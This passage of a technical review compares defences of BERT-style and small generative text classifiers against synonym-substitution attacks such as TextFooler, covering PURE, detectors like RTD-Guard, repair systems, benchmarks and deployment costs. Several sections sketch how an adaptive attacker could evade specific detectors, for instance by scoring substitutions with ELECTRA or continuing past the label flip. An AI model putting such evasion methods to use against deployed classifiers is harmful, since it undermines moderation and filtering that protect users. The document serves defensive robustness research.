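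Training at a high temperature tends to make the deployed model's confidence less well calibrated, although Wang and Lin attribute the gain to better calibration. To reach a confidence of 0.953 while T is 10, the network has to learn a gap of 30 between its raw scores. At prediction the scores are no longer divided by T, so the same gap gives a confidence of almost exactly 1. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with the attacks' default settings and list no recalibration step.

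Raina and colleagues also trained at a high temperature, but they recalibrated the model before attacking it. With T = 200 and rescaled gradients, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on MR rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy fell by one point. In Wang and Lin's test of DeBERTa on the same dataset, TTSO++ raised accuracy from 9.9% to 49.4%. The training settings differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a real gain of about 8 points is much more plausible than one of 40. The smaller gain is still worthwhile because it requires almost no extra computation.

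Label smoothing lowers confidence, which seems to cause less distortion than raising it. When Raina and colleagues reduced DeBERTa's confidence to barely above 50% for every text, its accuracy under TextFooler rose by only 3 points. Most of the 12-point gain from adversarial smoothing on SST-2 is therefore probably real, though Wang and colleagues don't report testing it with a recalibrated attack.

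### PURE

Wang and colleagues' own method, PURE (short for Purified Representation), adds a step between BERT's last layer and the classification layer, without changing the loss. The last layer produces a matrix with one row per word or piece of a word and, for BERT-base, 768 columns. PURE finds the direction in which these rows have the largest components overall and removes that component from every row.

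The tool for this is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple layers,

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each v is a direction, each u records how strongly each word follows that direction, and the weights σ run from largest to smallest. PURE deletes the first layer:

new X = X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ.

Take a text of three words with two numbers each. For the matrix below, the dominant direction v₁ is (0.6, 0.8).

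| Word | Original row | Amount along v₁ | Part removed | New row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (7, 1) | 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| 2 | (10, 5) | 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 | (6, 8) | (4, −3) |
| 3 | (5, 15) | 5 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.8 = 15 | (9, 12) | (−4, 3) |

Words 1 and 2 differed only along the dominant direction, so they are now identical. An attacker would gain very little by swapping one for the other, although the swap would tilt v₁ slightly because PURE recomputes v₁ for each text. The example loses one of its two dimensions, whereas BERT loses one of 768.

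Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the dominant direction mostly carries information that common words share and that helps little in predicting the label, and that attackers exploit this direction. Removing it spreads the word vectors more evenly, which should leave fewer weak spots near the boundary between labels.

After the subtraction, PURE passes the rows through self-attention with no trainable parameters, then averages them into a single vector for the classifier. The whole model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way with PURE in place. The implementation uses a fast randomised approximation of the decomposition, which also accounts for part of the gain. Training took 1.2 times as long as without PURE, and prediction took 1.1 times as long.

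On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 13.8% to 36.0%. Accuracy under TextFooler improved on all eight datasets. The largest gain was on SUBJ, which tests whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 67.9%. Clean accuracy fell most on CR, a set of customer reviews, by 3.5 points.

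The subtraction does little by itself. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the subtraction followed by plain averaging gave 10.3%, the attention step without the subtraction gave 16.1%, and the subtraction and the attention step together gave 30.4%. The subtraction may do little alone because the formula doesn't centre the rows first, so v₁ tends to point roughly towards their average. In the example, the average row shrinks from (7.3, 7) to (1.3, −1), so plain averaging produces a much smaller vector.

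The 30.4% is also the best result from the seven settings that Wang and colleagues tried on SST-2. The other six gave between 17.5% and 27.8%. Every setting was far better than no defence, but a defender who doesn't tune PURE should expect less than 30.4%.

PURE's benefit varies a great deal from model to model. The table shows results on SST-2 without and then with PURE.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
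| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 109 million | 92.1% → 90.9% | 6.3% → 30.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 95.2% → 94.7% | 10.4% → 16.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 96.5% → 95.0% | 9.9% → 37.8% |
| OPT-large | 331 million | 93.3% → 90.3% | 4.7% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 93.5% → 91.4% | 5.7% → 9.1% |

Qwen2.5 is a generative model, trained to predict the next word instead of hidden ones. PURE barely helped it under TextFooler and didn't help under PWWS. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models spread their dominant information over several directions, so removing one is not enough. They also suggest that models trained to predict hidden words rely more on nearby context, which confines the effect of a changed word to fewer dimensions. Removing three directions from Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, which supports the first explanation.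 Removing five added only another half point and cut clean accuracy to 87.6%. But the type of model can't be the whole explanation, since OPT is also generative and gained more than RoBERTa-large.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to models above their limit of one billion parameters. They also point out that the dominant direction may carry real meaning in some tasks, such as a key legal concept in legal text classification. An attacker who knows about PURE could look for substitutions that change the word vectors only perpendicular to the direction PURE removes. Wang and colleagues expect such an attack to be harder to build but did not try one.

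## Timed tests of detectors and input repair

Detectors and repair programs work only on the incoming text, so a company can use them if it rents its classifier from another firm and can't retrain it, or if it runs its own and doesn't want to change a model that already works well. They add computation to every prediction.

### How detectors find altered texts

Most detectors disturb the text slightly and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. Attack programs usually stop as soon as the label flips, so an altered text tends to lie just across the boundary between labels, and undoing one or two changes often flips the label back. The classifier usually gives much the same answer for an ordinary text when a word or two is missing.

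- WDR passes the score changes from its word-by-word deletions to a second, much smaller classifier, which has learned from examples of altered and unaltered texts.
- FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms, because attackers often end up with unusual words. It flags the text if this greatly lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label.
- GradMask uses a backward pass to find the words with the most influence on the label, masks them, and checks how far the confidence moves.
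- RDE doesn't change the text. It fits a probability distribution to the vectors that the classifier computes for ordinary texts, and flags a text whose vector would be very unlikely under that distribution.

WDR and FGWS need only the classifier's outputs, while GradMask and RDE need access to its internals. Two more basic methods, MLE and PPL, often serve as baselines. MLE fits a simpler distribution than RDE, and PPL flags texts to which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns a low probability.

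### RTD-Guard step by step

RTD-Guard, the 2026 detector by Zhu and colleagues, looks for the substituted words themselves. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose original training closely resembles this task. In that training, one network replaces about 15% of the words in a text with plausible guesses, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to classify each word as original or replaced. RTD-Guard uses this discriminator without further training.

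1. The discriminator gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the text with and without the masks.
4. The program takes the classifier's confidence in its first label, subtracts its confidence in that same label after masking, and squares the difference.
5. It flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means the confidence moved by more than 0.3.

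The classifier first labeled the police item with the "hoax battalion leiter" as world news, with a confidence of 0.54. The discriminator marked "hoax", "battalion", most of "leiter" and a harmless "chief" in the headline. With these masked, the classifier returned to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. The score is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, and the program flags the text.

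GradMask works less well when it masks this many words. The most influential words in an unaltered review usually carry its opinion, such as "excellent" or "dull", so masking several of them changes the classifier's answer even when there has been no attack. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's F1 score dropped as the number of masks grew, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. Their explanation is that RTD-Guard masks words that look out of place, which in ordinary writing are typically names or rare terms that seldom decide the label. Deleting the suspicious words or replacing them with a language model's guesses worked about as well as masking them.

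### Times and detection scores

Zhu and colleagues timed each detector on 2,444 texts from their AG News and TextFooler test set, using an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The catch rates use a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered texts. BAE is the attack that takes its replacement words from a language model.

| Method | Total time | Multiple of undefended time | TextFooler texts caught | F1, TextFooler | BAE texts caught |
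| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended BERT | 8.9 s | 1 | none | none | none |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 4.0 | 97.5% | 94.9 | 98.1% |
| MLE | 40.6 s | 4.6 | 78.3% | 83.2 | 68.3% |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 7.2 | 95.8% | 93.3 | 89.6% |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 8.8 | 82.4% | 85.7 | 65.0% |
| PPL | 123.1 s | 13.8 | 69.5% | 77.5 | 23.0% |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 18.9 | 95.4% | 93.1 | 90.6% |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 43.2 | 96.5% | 93.8 | 91.4% |

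RTD-Guard was the fastest and most accurate detector. It took about four times as long as the classifier alone, although Zhu and colleagues describe its time as only marginally higher. The delay is still small, at 14.4 milliseconds per text.

The ranking of the slower methods depends heavily on how well each was implemented. RDE needs one forward pass and a short calculation, and FGWS needs two passes and some dictionary look-ups, so neither should take seven or nine times as long as plain classification. A careful implementation of RDE might well be faster than RTD-Guard. WDR has much less room for improvement because it needs one pass per word.

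Smaller discriminators save less time than their size suggests. The total time was 33.1 seconds with a 110-million-parameter discriminator and 28.8 seconds with a 14-million-parameter one. Subtracting two runs of the classifier leaves 15.3 and 11.0 seconds for the discriminator, compared with 17.5 seconds for the standard 335-million-parameter version. Even the smallest discriminator took longer than one run of the BERT classifier, which is eight times its size, so most of its time probably went on overhead such as splitting texts into tokens and moving data.

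The smallest discriminator caught 96.1% of the news items altered by TextFooler and 90.9% of those altered by BAE. The middle one caught 97.5% and 97.1%, nearly matching the largest with a third of the memory. The middle one looks like the best choice for most operators, while the smallest, which needs about 56 megabytes, would suit a phone. All three work only in English, and another language would need its own discriminator.

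### Conflicting results for RDE and WDR

Sabir and colleagues tested some of the same detectors and got very different results. On AG News, their version of RDE caught 65.8% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered ones. On SST-2, it caught 0.2% while wrongly flagging 8%. Flagging 8% of texts at random would have caught 8% of the altered ones, so RDE was rating altered sentences as more normal than unaltered ones. The test included misspellings as well as synonyms, but a fault in the implementation, or a distribution fitted badly to short sentences, seems a more likely explanation for a result so far below chance.

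The times differ just as much. Sabir and colleagues measured 5.03 seconds per news item for WDR, 32 times as long as the 0.157 seconds that Zhu and colleagues measured. Sabir and colleagues used a slower graphics card, the T4, but that explains only part of the difference. Published speed comparisons are therefore unreliable unless the same team timed both methods with equal care. Sabir and colleagues report that their own detector extracts its features "about 83 times faster" than its rivals, but this average includes a method that takes 18 seconds per text. Their detector is about 1.6 times as fast as RDE.

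### Masking a fixed number of words

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) presents a method that falls between WDR, which tests every word, and RTD-Guard, which runs a single masked pass. GPS ranks the words by gradient, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each mask moves the vector for the whole text. Masking a word moved the vector about twice as far in altered texts as in unaltered ones. A small network with 257,154 parameters takes the measurements in word order and determines whether the text is flagged.

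The ranking takes one forward and one backward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 23 forward passes with 20 masks and 8 with five. On texts altered by BERT-Attack, GPS with five masks achieved over 98% of its performance with fifty. GPS took 28 to 249 seconds in that test, depending on the dataset and the number of masks. TextShield, a detector that computes four different gradient measures, took 111 to 233 seconds. A method that checks how steeply the loss rises around a text took 51 to 86 seconds.

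Tuck and Verma report an accuracy of over 85% for GPS. It averaged 88.5% over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, but fell below 85% in five of them, with a low of 75.5%. Half the texts in each test set were altered, so guessing would score 50%. GPS also depends on being trained on a similar attack. When it was trained on misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 score dropped from 94.3 to 64.9.

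### Repair with synonyms

Flagging a text does not identify its correct label, so *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a repair step to its detector. Each of the four gradient measures estimates how strongly every word influences the label. A separate small LSTM processes each measure, and a further layer combines their outputs. If the text is flagged, *TextShield* selects the words whose influence is more than 40% of the way from the lowest value in the text to the highest, replaces each with its most common synonym, and classifies the text again.

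Shen and colleagues report that TextShield takes 80 to 90 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT alone. They list 20 to 30 milliseconds for the first classification, about 60 for the detector, and another 20 to 30 for the repair and second classification. The reported total therefore matches a text that the detector doesn't flag, which takes about 3.4 times as long as with BERT alone. A flagged text should take 100 to 120 milliseconds, or about 4.4 times as long. These times probably refer to a batch of eight texts, because Zhu and colleagues measured 3.6 milliseconds per text on the same type of card. If so, TextShield delays each text by under 10 milliseconds, much like RTD-Guard.

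TextShield raised BERT's accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler from 45.5% to 89.5% for news items and from 28.0% to 86.5% for film reviews. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 0.6 points for the news and 4.0 points for the reviews. The detector was not trained on the attack used to test it, which makes the comparison fairer than many. Training it takes about an hour and requires 2,000 altered texts per label from other attacks.

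### The 6.94 seconds of EDIT

Sabir and colleagues present a system called EDIT in *Alert-ME*. Its detector uses BERT's attention weights, their gradients and word frequencies. It can extract all of these in 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. When the detector flags a text, a second program identifies the words that the attacker probably changed. For each word, EDIT collects up to 30 replacements from three sources and tests them on the classifier. It favours replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the current label, stay close in meaning and are common in the training data. This search resembles an attack in reverse and uses a similar number of queries. If no replacement works, EDIT alerts a human analyst.

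The paper's summary gives an average of 6.94 seconds to detect and repair one altered text, and repair takes most of that time. Individual averages ranged from 1.68 to 26.44 seconds, with film reviews at the slow end. Texts that the detector lets through skip the repair. Sabir and colleagues put detection alone at one to two seconds, well above the feature times in their table, and recommend the repair step mainly for work that can wait.

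EDIT counts a repair as successful only if the detector no longer flags the text and the label has changed. That makes sense for an altered text, whose label is wrong. But when the detector wrongly flags an unaltered text whose label is correct, a successful repair makes the label wrong. In the tests, about 69% of wrongly flagged texts ended up with the correct label, so the repair may have turned a correct label into a wrong one for up to 31%.

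### Rewriting every text

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) present ATINTER, which has no detector and passes every incoming text through T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. To train it, they ran TextFooler on the whole training set and taught T5 to turn each altered text back into the original. The training data also included partly altered texts from each attack, and original texts that T5 had to copy unchanged.

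Preparing the rewriter takes a lot of computation. TextFooler averaged 95 queries per sentence on SST-2, so attacking the 67,000 training sentences takes about 6.4 million forward passes, compared with the equivalent of 0.6 million for three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. However, one rewriter can serve several classifiers. One trained to protect BERT on SST-2 also cut TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa from 95.0% to 74.9%.

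A prediction took 95 milliseconds with ATINTER, which uses T5-base to rewrite the input before BERT-base classifies it. It took 22 milliseconds with SHIELD, which retrains only the classifier's last layer and so runs at about BERT's speed. T5-base has about twice as many parameters as BERT-base, which suggests that rewriting and classifying together should take three times the computation of classifying alone. ATINTER took 4.3 times as long as SHIELD, probably because T5 generates its output one token at a time.

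The rewriter's benefit varied widely by dataset and attack. On AG News, it reduced TextFooler's success rate from 81.8% to 27.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On SST-2, it reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.2% to 76.0%, but BAE succeeded about as often with the rewriter as without it.

Larger rewriters did better. The table gives the average share of attacks on SST-2 that failed, over five attack programs.

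| Rewriter | Parameters | Attacks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small | 60 million | 21.9% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 29.4% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 37.8% |
| T5-3b | 3 billion | 45.9% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout. The trend suggests that a current large language model would repair texts even better, but Gupta and colleagues stopped at 3 billion parameters, already 27 times the size of the classifier being protected. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads a text and writes it out again needs roughly 2 × 8 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 145 times the computation of one pass through BERT, which has 0.11 billion parameters. BERT can label a million news items in about an hour on one card, so rewriting them would take six such cards about a day. SelfDenoise repeats this kind of work for every copy it classifies.

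### Votes after random replacement

A much simpler kind of repair replaces words at random, which may remove the attacker's words. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (El Lel et al., 2025) makes nine copies of each text and replaces about a third of the words in each, leaving out function words, with random words from the training data. The classifier labels all nine copies, and the program averages the results. This takes nine forward passes per prediction, fewer than randomized smoothing takes at the benchmark's settings, but it provides no certificate. Fewer than five copies gave too little variety, and fifteen added hardly anything.

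Averaged over three attacks, three kinds of classifier and two sets of reviews, the method labelled 83.7% of altered texts correctly, compared with 75.7% for voting with random synonyms and 70.3% for FGWS. El Lel and colleagues expected replacing the most influential words more often to help, but results improved steadily as they moved towards choosing words evenly. Using another classifier to combine all three methods raised the figure to 93.2%. This combination has to run every method on every text, and the researchers consider it too demanding for large or real-time services.

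### False alarms

Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. Real traffic is nothing like that. Suppose a platform receives a million texts a day and one in a thousand is altered. A detector that catches 97.5% of altered texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, as RTD-Guard did on AG News, would produce

- 975 correct flags, from 1,000 altered texts;
- 99,900 false alarms, from 999,000 unaltered texts.

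Of the 100,875 flags, 99% are wrong. The detector's F1 score is 0.94 when half the texts are altered, but 0.02 in this stream.

| Share of texts that are altered | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |

If one text in a thousand has been altered, a detector can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of unaltered texts if half of its flags are to be correct. None of these detectors has been shown to catch a high share of altered texts at that false-positive rate. In a test on 500 news items and 500 film reviews, EDIT wrongly flagged 4.0% of the news items and 10.2% of the reviews.

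A detector has more evidence to use when an attacker develops his texts on the live service. TextFooler averages 317 queries per news item, so an attacker producing 1,000 altered texts would send the service about 317,000 trial versions, many of them from the same few accounts. Counting the detector's flags for each account would then be far more informative than judging each text alone. This evidence is missing when an attacker practises on his own copy of the model, because the trial versions never reach the service.

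### The price of handling the flags

If a moderator takes 30 seconds per flag and earns $20 an hour, reviewing 100,875 flags takes about 840 hours and costs $16,800 a day, or $17 for each altered text found. RTD-Guard's extra computation for the same million texts takes about three hours on one graphics card, which costs $3 at a dollar an hour. The total cost of using the detector therefore depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, whether it takes 35 seconds or 384 on the test set.

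Automatic repair is far cheaper than review. At 6.94 seconds per flag, EDIT would need about 194 hours of computing time a day, which is about eight cards running continuously. But if it spoiled 31% of wrongly flagged texts, it would create up to 31,000 wrong labels a day while correcting fewer than 1,000.

EDIT itself sent analysts only 0.2% of unaltered film reviews and 0.4% of unaltered news items. At those rates, a million texts would produce 2,000 to 4,000 alerts, or 17 to 33 hours of work. This estimate is rough because the percentages represent one and two texts out of 500. The alerts are also weak evidence of an attack. Altered texts triggered them at rates of 0% and 0.8%, so if one text in a thousand were altered, nearly all alerts would be for unaltered texts.

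Rewriting every text avoids flags altogether. ATINTER would need about 26 hours of computing for a million texts, slightly more than one card can do in a day. It lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy on AG News, which would mean about 2,000 new mistakes among the honest texts, but it would stop about 550 of 1,000 TextFooler attacks. The 0.2 points are a difference of two texts in a test of 1,000, so the real loss could be zero or several times as large. An operator also has to weigh how serious each mistake is, because a phishing message that gets through can do much more harm than a misclassified film review.

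A defense can also send only flagged texts to a slower, more accurate classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a second model that takes ten times as long as the first roughly doubles the total classification time.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Of these systems, only EDIT comes with a test against an adaptive attack. Sabir and colleagues modified three attack programs to accept a substitution only if it left the classifier's attention weights and gradients nearly unchanged. In most cases, the modified attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection less than 14% of the time, and at the strictest settings they often never did.

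This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ordinary TextFooler did better, with up to 36% against RoBERTa on AG News. An attacker who knows the defence can always choose the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should never do worse. The restriction evidently weakened the attack more than it helped it avoid detection. A harder test would let the attack query EDIT's detector directly and keep the substitutions that make detection less likely.

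Zhu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Tuck and Verma report no adaptive test, and their altered texts come from attacks on the undefended classifier. Such texts can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as they did with A2T training. Gupta and colleagues let the attack programs query the rewriter and classifier together. This is a harder test, which may partly explain why ATINTER's scores look modest beside TextShield's. They did not try an attack aimed at the rewriter, and they advise anyone who deploys it to check for such attacks. El Lel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew their defence could weaken it.

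An attacker could try to evade RTD-Guard by scoring each candidate word with its publicly available discriminator, ELECTRA, and using only words that it classifies as original. Choosing words that suit their context isn't enough. BAE does this, but it doesn't select words to deceive ELECTRA, and RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the news items it altered. The attacker could also keep substituting words after the label has flipped. In the three examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was only 0.54, 0.72 and 0.63. With enough further substitutions, the wrong label might remain when any five words are masked, and the confidence would then barely change when RTD-Guard applied its masks.

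## Comparisons of defences under the same conditions

Researchers usually test their own new defences under attack rules they choose, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In 2021, Li and colleagues built TextDefender, a benchmark that tested eleven defences of BERT against the same attacks under the same rules. The benchmark is old, but researchers still use its rules and software.

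### The 2021 benchmark

Some attack programs will replace every word in a sentence unless limited, and no defence can do much against that. Li and colleagues therefore chose limits on the attacker by experiment. For example, they raised the number of synonyms allowed per word and stopped at 50 because BERT's accuracy hardly fell any further. They tested only greedy attacks because more thorough searches, such as particle swarm optimisation, were very slow and did badly under the cap on queries.

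The table gives results on AG News. Li and colleagues report no run times, so the last two columns give counts rather than times. Training is measured in multiples of ordinary fine-tuning, and FreeLB's figure assumes the software's default of five ascent steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Training | Passes per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
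| Undefended BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | about 317 passes per altered text | 1 |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 5 | 1 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | about 1 | 100 |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | about 1 | 100 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 30 | 1 |

Each score under attack comes from 1,000 texts, so its margin of error is about ±3 points. Data augmentation and RanMASK therefore show no clear difference under TextFooler, while FreeLB++'s 13-point lead is far too large to be due to chance. Data augmentation also had an advantage, because it requires the defender to know which attack to train on.

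FreeLB++ requires the most training computation of the methods in the table. Over ten epochs on AG News's 120,000 training items, its 29 extra forward–backward pairs per text take about as much computation as 104 million forward passes. RanMASK adds 99 forward passes to every prediction, so it exceeds that total after about 1.05 million texts, which a platform classifying a million texts a day would reach on the second day.

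RanMASK beat FreeLB++ by nearly 8 points under BERT-Attack. But on IMDB, where RanMASK and SAFER used 16 copies and FreeLB++ used 10 ascent steps, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks in the benchmark. Under TextFooler, it scored 45.3%, against 39.5% for SAFER, 22.0% for RanMASK, 19.0% for data augmentation and 10.3% for the undefended model. These results may somewhat overstate its lead, because Li and colleagues designed FreeLB++ and chose its number of steps by experiment, whereas most of the other defences kept the settings from their original papers.

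### A second team's results

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested several of the same defences under the same limits. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, with the gain over each team's own undefended BERT in brackets.

| Defence | Li and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended BERT | 19.1% | 36.8% |
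| ASCC | 28.2% (+9.1) | 41.2% (+4.4) |
| SAFER | 31.8% (+12.7) | 46.7% (+9.9) |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% (+12.7) | 47.5% (+10.7) |
| FreeLB | 31.6% (+12.5) | 49.9% (+13.1) |
| RanMASK | 37.9% (+18.8) | 54.6% (+17.8) |

The undefended models' scores differ by almost 18 points, and it is unclear why. Both models are BERT-base and were tested under the same rules, their clean accuracies are within a point of each other, and TextFooler averaged 317 queries against both. The gains over these models agree to within 5 points, so a defence's gain over an undefended model from the same paper is far more informative than its raw score.

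On IMDB, by contrast, the two teams' figures are close for the undefended models (10.3% and 11.9%) and for FreeLB (29.4% and 28.9%), but differ more for SAFER (39.5% and 50.5%) and RanMASK (22.0% and 35.8%). The teams may have used different numbers of random copies.

### Shared synonym sets

Like DNE and ASCC, SAFER does much better when it uses the attacker's synonyms. Using them raised its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6%, and its gain over the undefended model from 12.7 to 27.5 points.

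SAFER beats RanMASK by almost 9 points when the attack uses the same synonym list as the defence, but loses by 6 points when it does not. Testing a synonym-based defence against an attack with the same list makes the defence look about twice as good as it would be against an attacker with a different list.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers always assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list. That is sensible for a benchmark but may be slightly too strict, because the attacker's synonyms came from TextFooler's default set of word vectors, which is public and which a real defender could also download. SAFER might perform close to its higher score against an attacker who uses TextFooler with its default synonyms, but an attacker who collects synonyms elsewhere could push it below its lower score.

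### Measured run times

Wang and colleagues, who proposed PURE, timed several defences for BERT on MRPC using a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. They also report how many percentage points each defence took off the attack success rate, averaged over TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. The last column below shows the same reduction recalculated from the accuracies elsewhere in their paper.

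| Defence | Training time | Prediction time | Gain as printed | Gain recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended BERT | 1.0 | 1.0 | none | none |
| Flooding-X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AdvFooler | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| SAFER | 1.1 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PURE, random decomposition | 1.2 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| TAVAT | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
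| PURE, exact decomposition | 1.9 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| DNE | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 17.0 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| PGD | 3.3 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| InfoBERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Three of the printed gains are wrong. The three attacks succeeded 96.1% of the time on average against the undefended model and 95.6% against SAFER, so SAFER's gain is about half a point. The same calculation gives 17.0 for DNE, so Wang and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two entries. The swap matters because it makes SAFER look like the best trade-off in the table, with a 17-point gain for a tenth more training time and no added prediction time.

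The other error is in the gain printed for the version of PURE that uses an exact decomposition instead of the fast random one. This version classified 75.8% of unaltered pairs correctly, and between 3.9% and 6.4% under the three attacks. The attacks therefore removed 93.2% of its accuracy on average, which makes the gain 2.8 points rather than the printed 13.7. Using the wrong dataset would not explain this figure either, since the SST-2 results would give about 18.

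### Run times and counted passes

PGD and FreeLB took only a little over half as long as expected from their pass counts. InfoBERT also ran five steps but took longer than FreeLB, probably because of its extra loss terms. TAVAT's 1.6 is not comparable with these figures, because Wang and colleagues set the other three methods to five steps but left TAVAT at its original setting.

Wang and Lin timed some of the same methods on RoBERTa-base, with five steps each and the same type of card. On MRPC, TAVAT took 3.9 times as long as ordinary training, FreeLB 3.1 times and PGD 10.2 times. PGD's multiplier was three times the one in the PURE paper and well above its pass count of 6. Passes alone can't push the multiplier above that count, so the program must have spent a lot of time on something else. PGD's multiplier was 6.3 on SST-2 and 4.1 on a set of commonsense questions. Because it varies so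 much, the pass counts are a better guide to what a careful implementation would need.

The prediction times differ even more. SAFER's prediction time of 1.0 makes little sense unless Wang and colleagues ran just one copy or the card had enough spare capacity to process all the copies at once. SAFER's negligible gain on MRPC suggests they ran a single copy. Hoang and colleagues timed predictions on the IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, which took 75 seconds with the undefended BERT, 1,772 with SAFER and 1,752 with RanMASK. Both defences therefore took about 23 times as long as the undefended model, somewhat more than the 16 times expected from the benchmark's number of copies.

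I expect the preprocessing time missing from the DNE and SAFER figures to matter less than these discrepancies, because a defender can build the synonym sets once and reuse them when retraining the model.

### Votes that hide the way

A defence that classifies randomly altered copies of a text can either average the raw scores or count each copy's label as one vote. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Clean accuracy was 94.3% with both methods.

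Suppose all 100 copies of a news item get the label "sport", each with a confidence of 0.9. The attacker tries a synonym that lowers every copy's confidence to 0.7. If the service returns the average confidence, he sees the drop, keeps the synonym and looks for another. If it returns the votes, the count stays at 100 to 0, so he concludes the synonym is useless and gives up on that word. Two more such synonyms might have changed the label, but the vote counts give him no way to find them.

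RanMASK makes the point even more clearly. With only 5% of the words masked, it scored 21.5% with averaging, barely above the undefended model's 19.1%, and 68.6% with voting. With 90% masked, voting raised the score only from 37.9% to 47.9%. Copies that hide nine words in ten probably disagree more often, so the vote count still moves when a word changes and gives the attacker something to follow. (Li and colleagues also give figures for TextBugger, but some of them are their BERT-Attack results, so I would rely only on those for TextFooler.)

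Raina and colleagues produced the same problem by making a model extremely confident. Li and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to defences that don't vote and recommend averaging in tests.

The reason an attack fails matters, because a service can hide its confidence scores by returning only the label, without running 100 copies. Hiding the scores also does not stop attacks that use only labels. Hoang and colleagues ran one that succeeded on 38% of texts against an undefended BERT.

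### Noise inside the network

Hoang and colleagues' AdvFooler is designed to disrupt the attacker's search and needs no training. At each prediction, it adds random numbers to the vectors in each layer of the network, so the same text gets slightly different confidence scores each time. The operator picks the largest noise level that lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

With noise of variance ν in one layer, the attacker's measure of a word's importance becomes

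measured importance = true importance + error,

where the error averages zero and has variance ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). Here a and b are the gradients of the correct label's score with respect to that layer, for the text with and without the word. (The paper prints this without the squares, which looks like a slip.)

If two words have true importances of 0.10 and 0.06, and each returned confidence has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the two noisy confidences has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The attacker then ranks the words in the wrong order 29% of the time. Over a whole text, he wastes many substitutions on words that have little effect on the classifier's output.

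AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB. Adding it to a FreeLB model raised that model's accuracy on AG News from 49.9% to 63.2%. Wang and colleagues found much less benefit on short texts, where AdvFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 11.6% on SST-2 and from 2.3% to 4.7% on MRPC. Predictions took 2.6% longer with AdvFooler on IMDB, but Wang and colleagues measured a 50% increase on MRPC.

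### PURE with and without randomness

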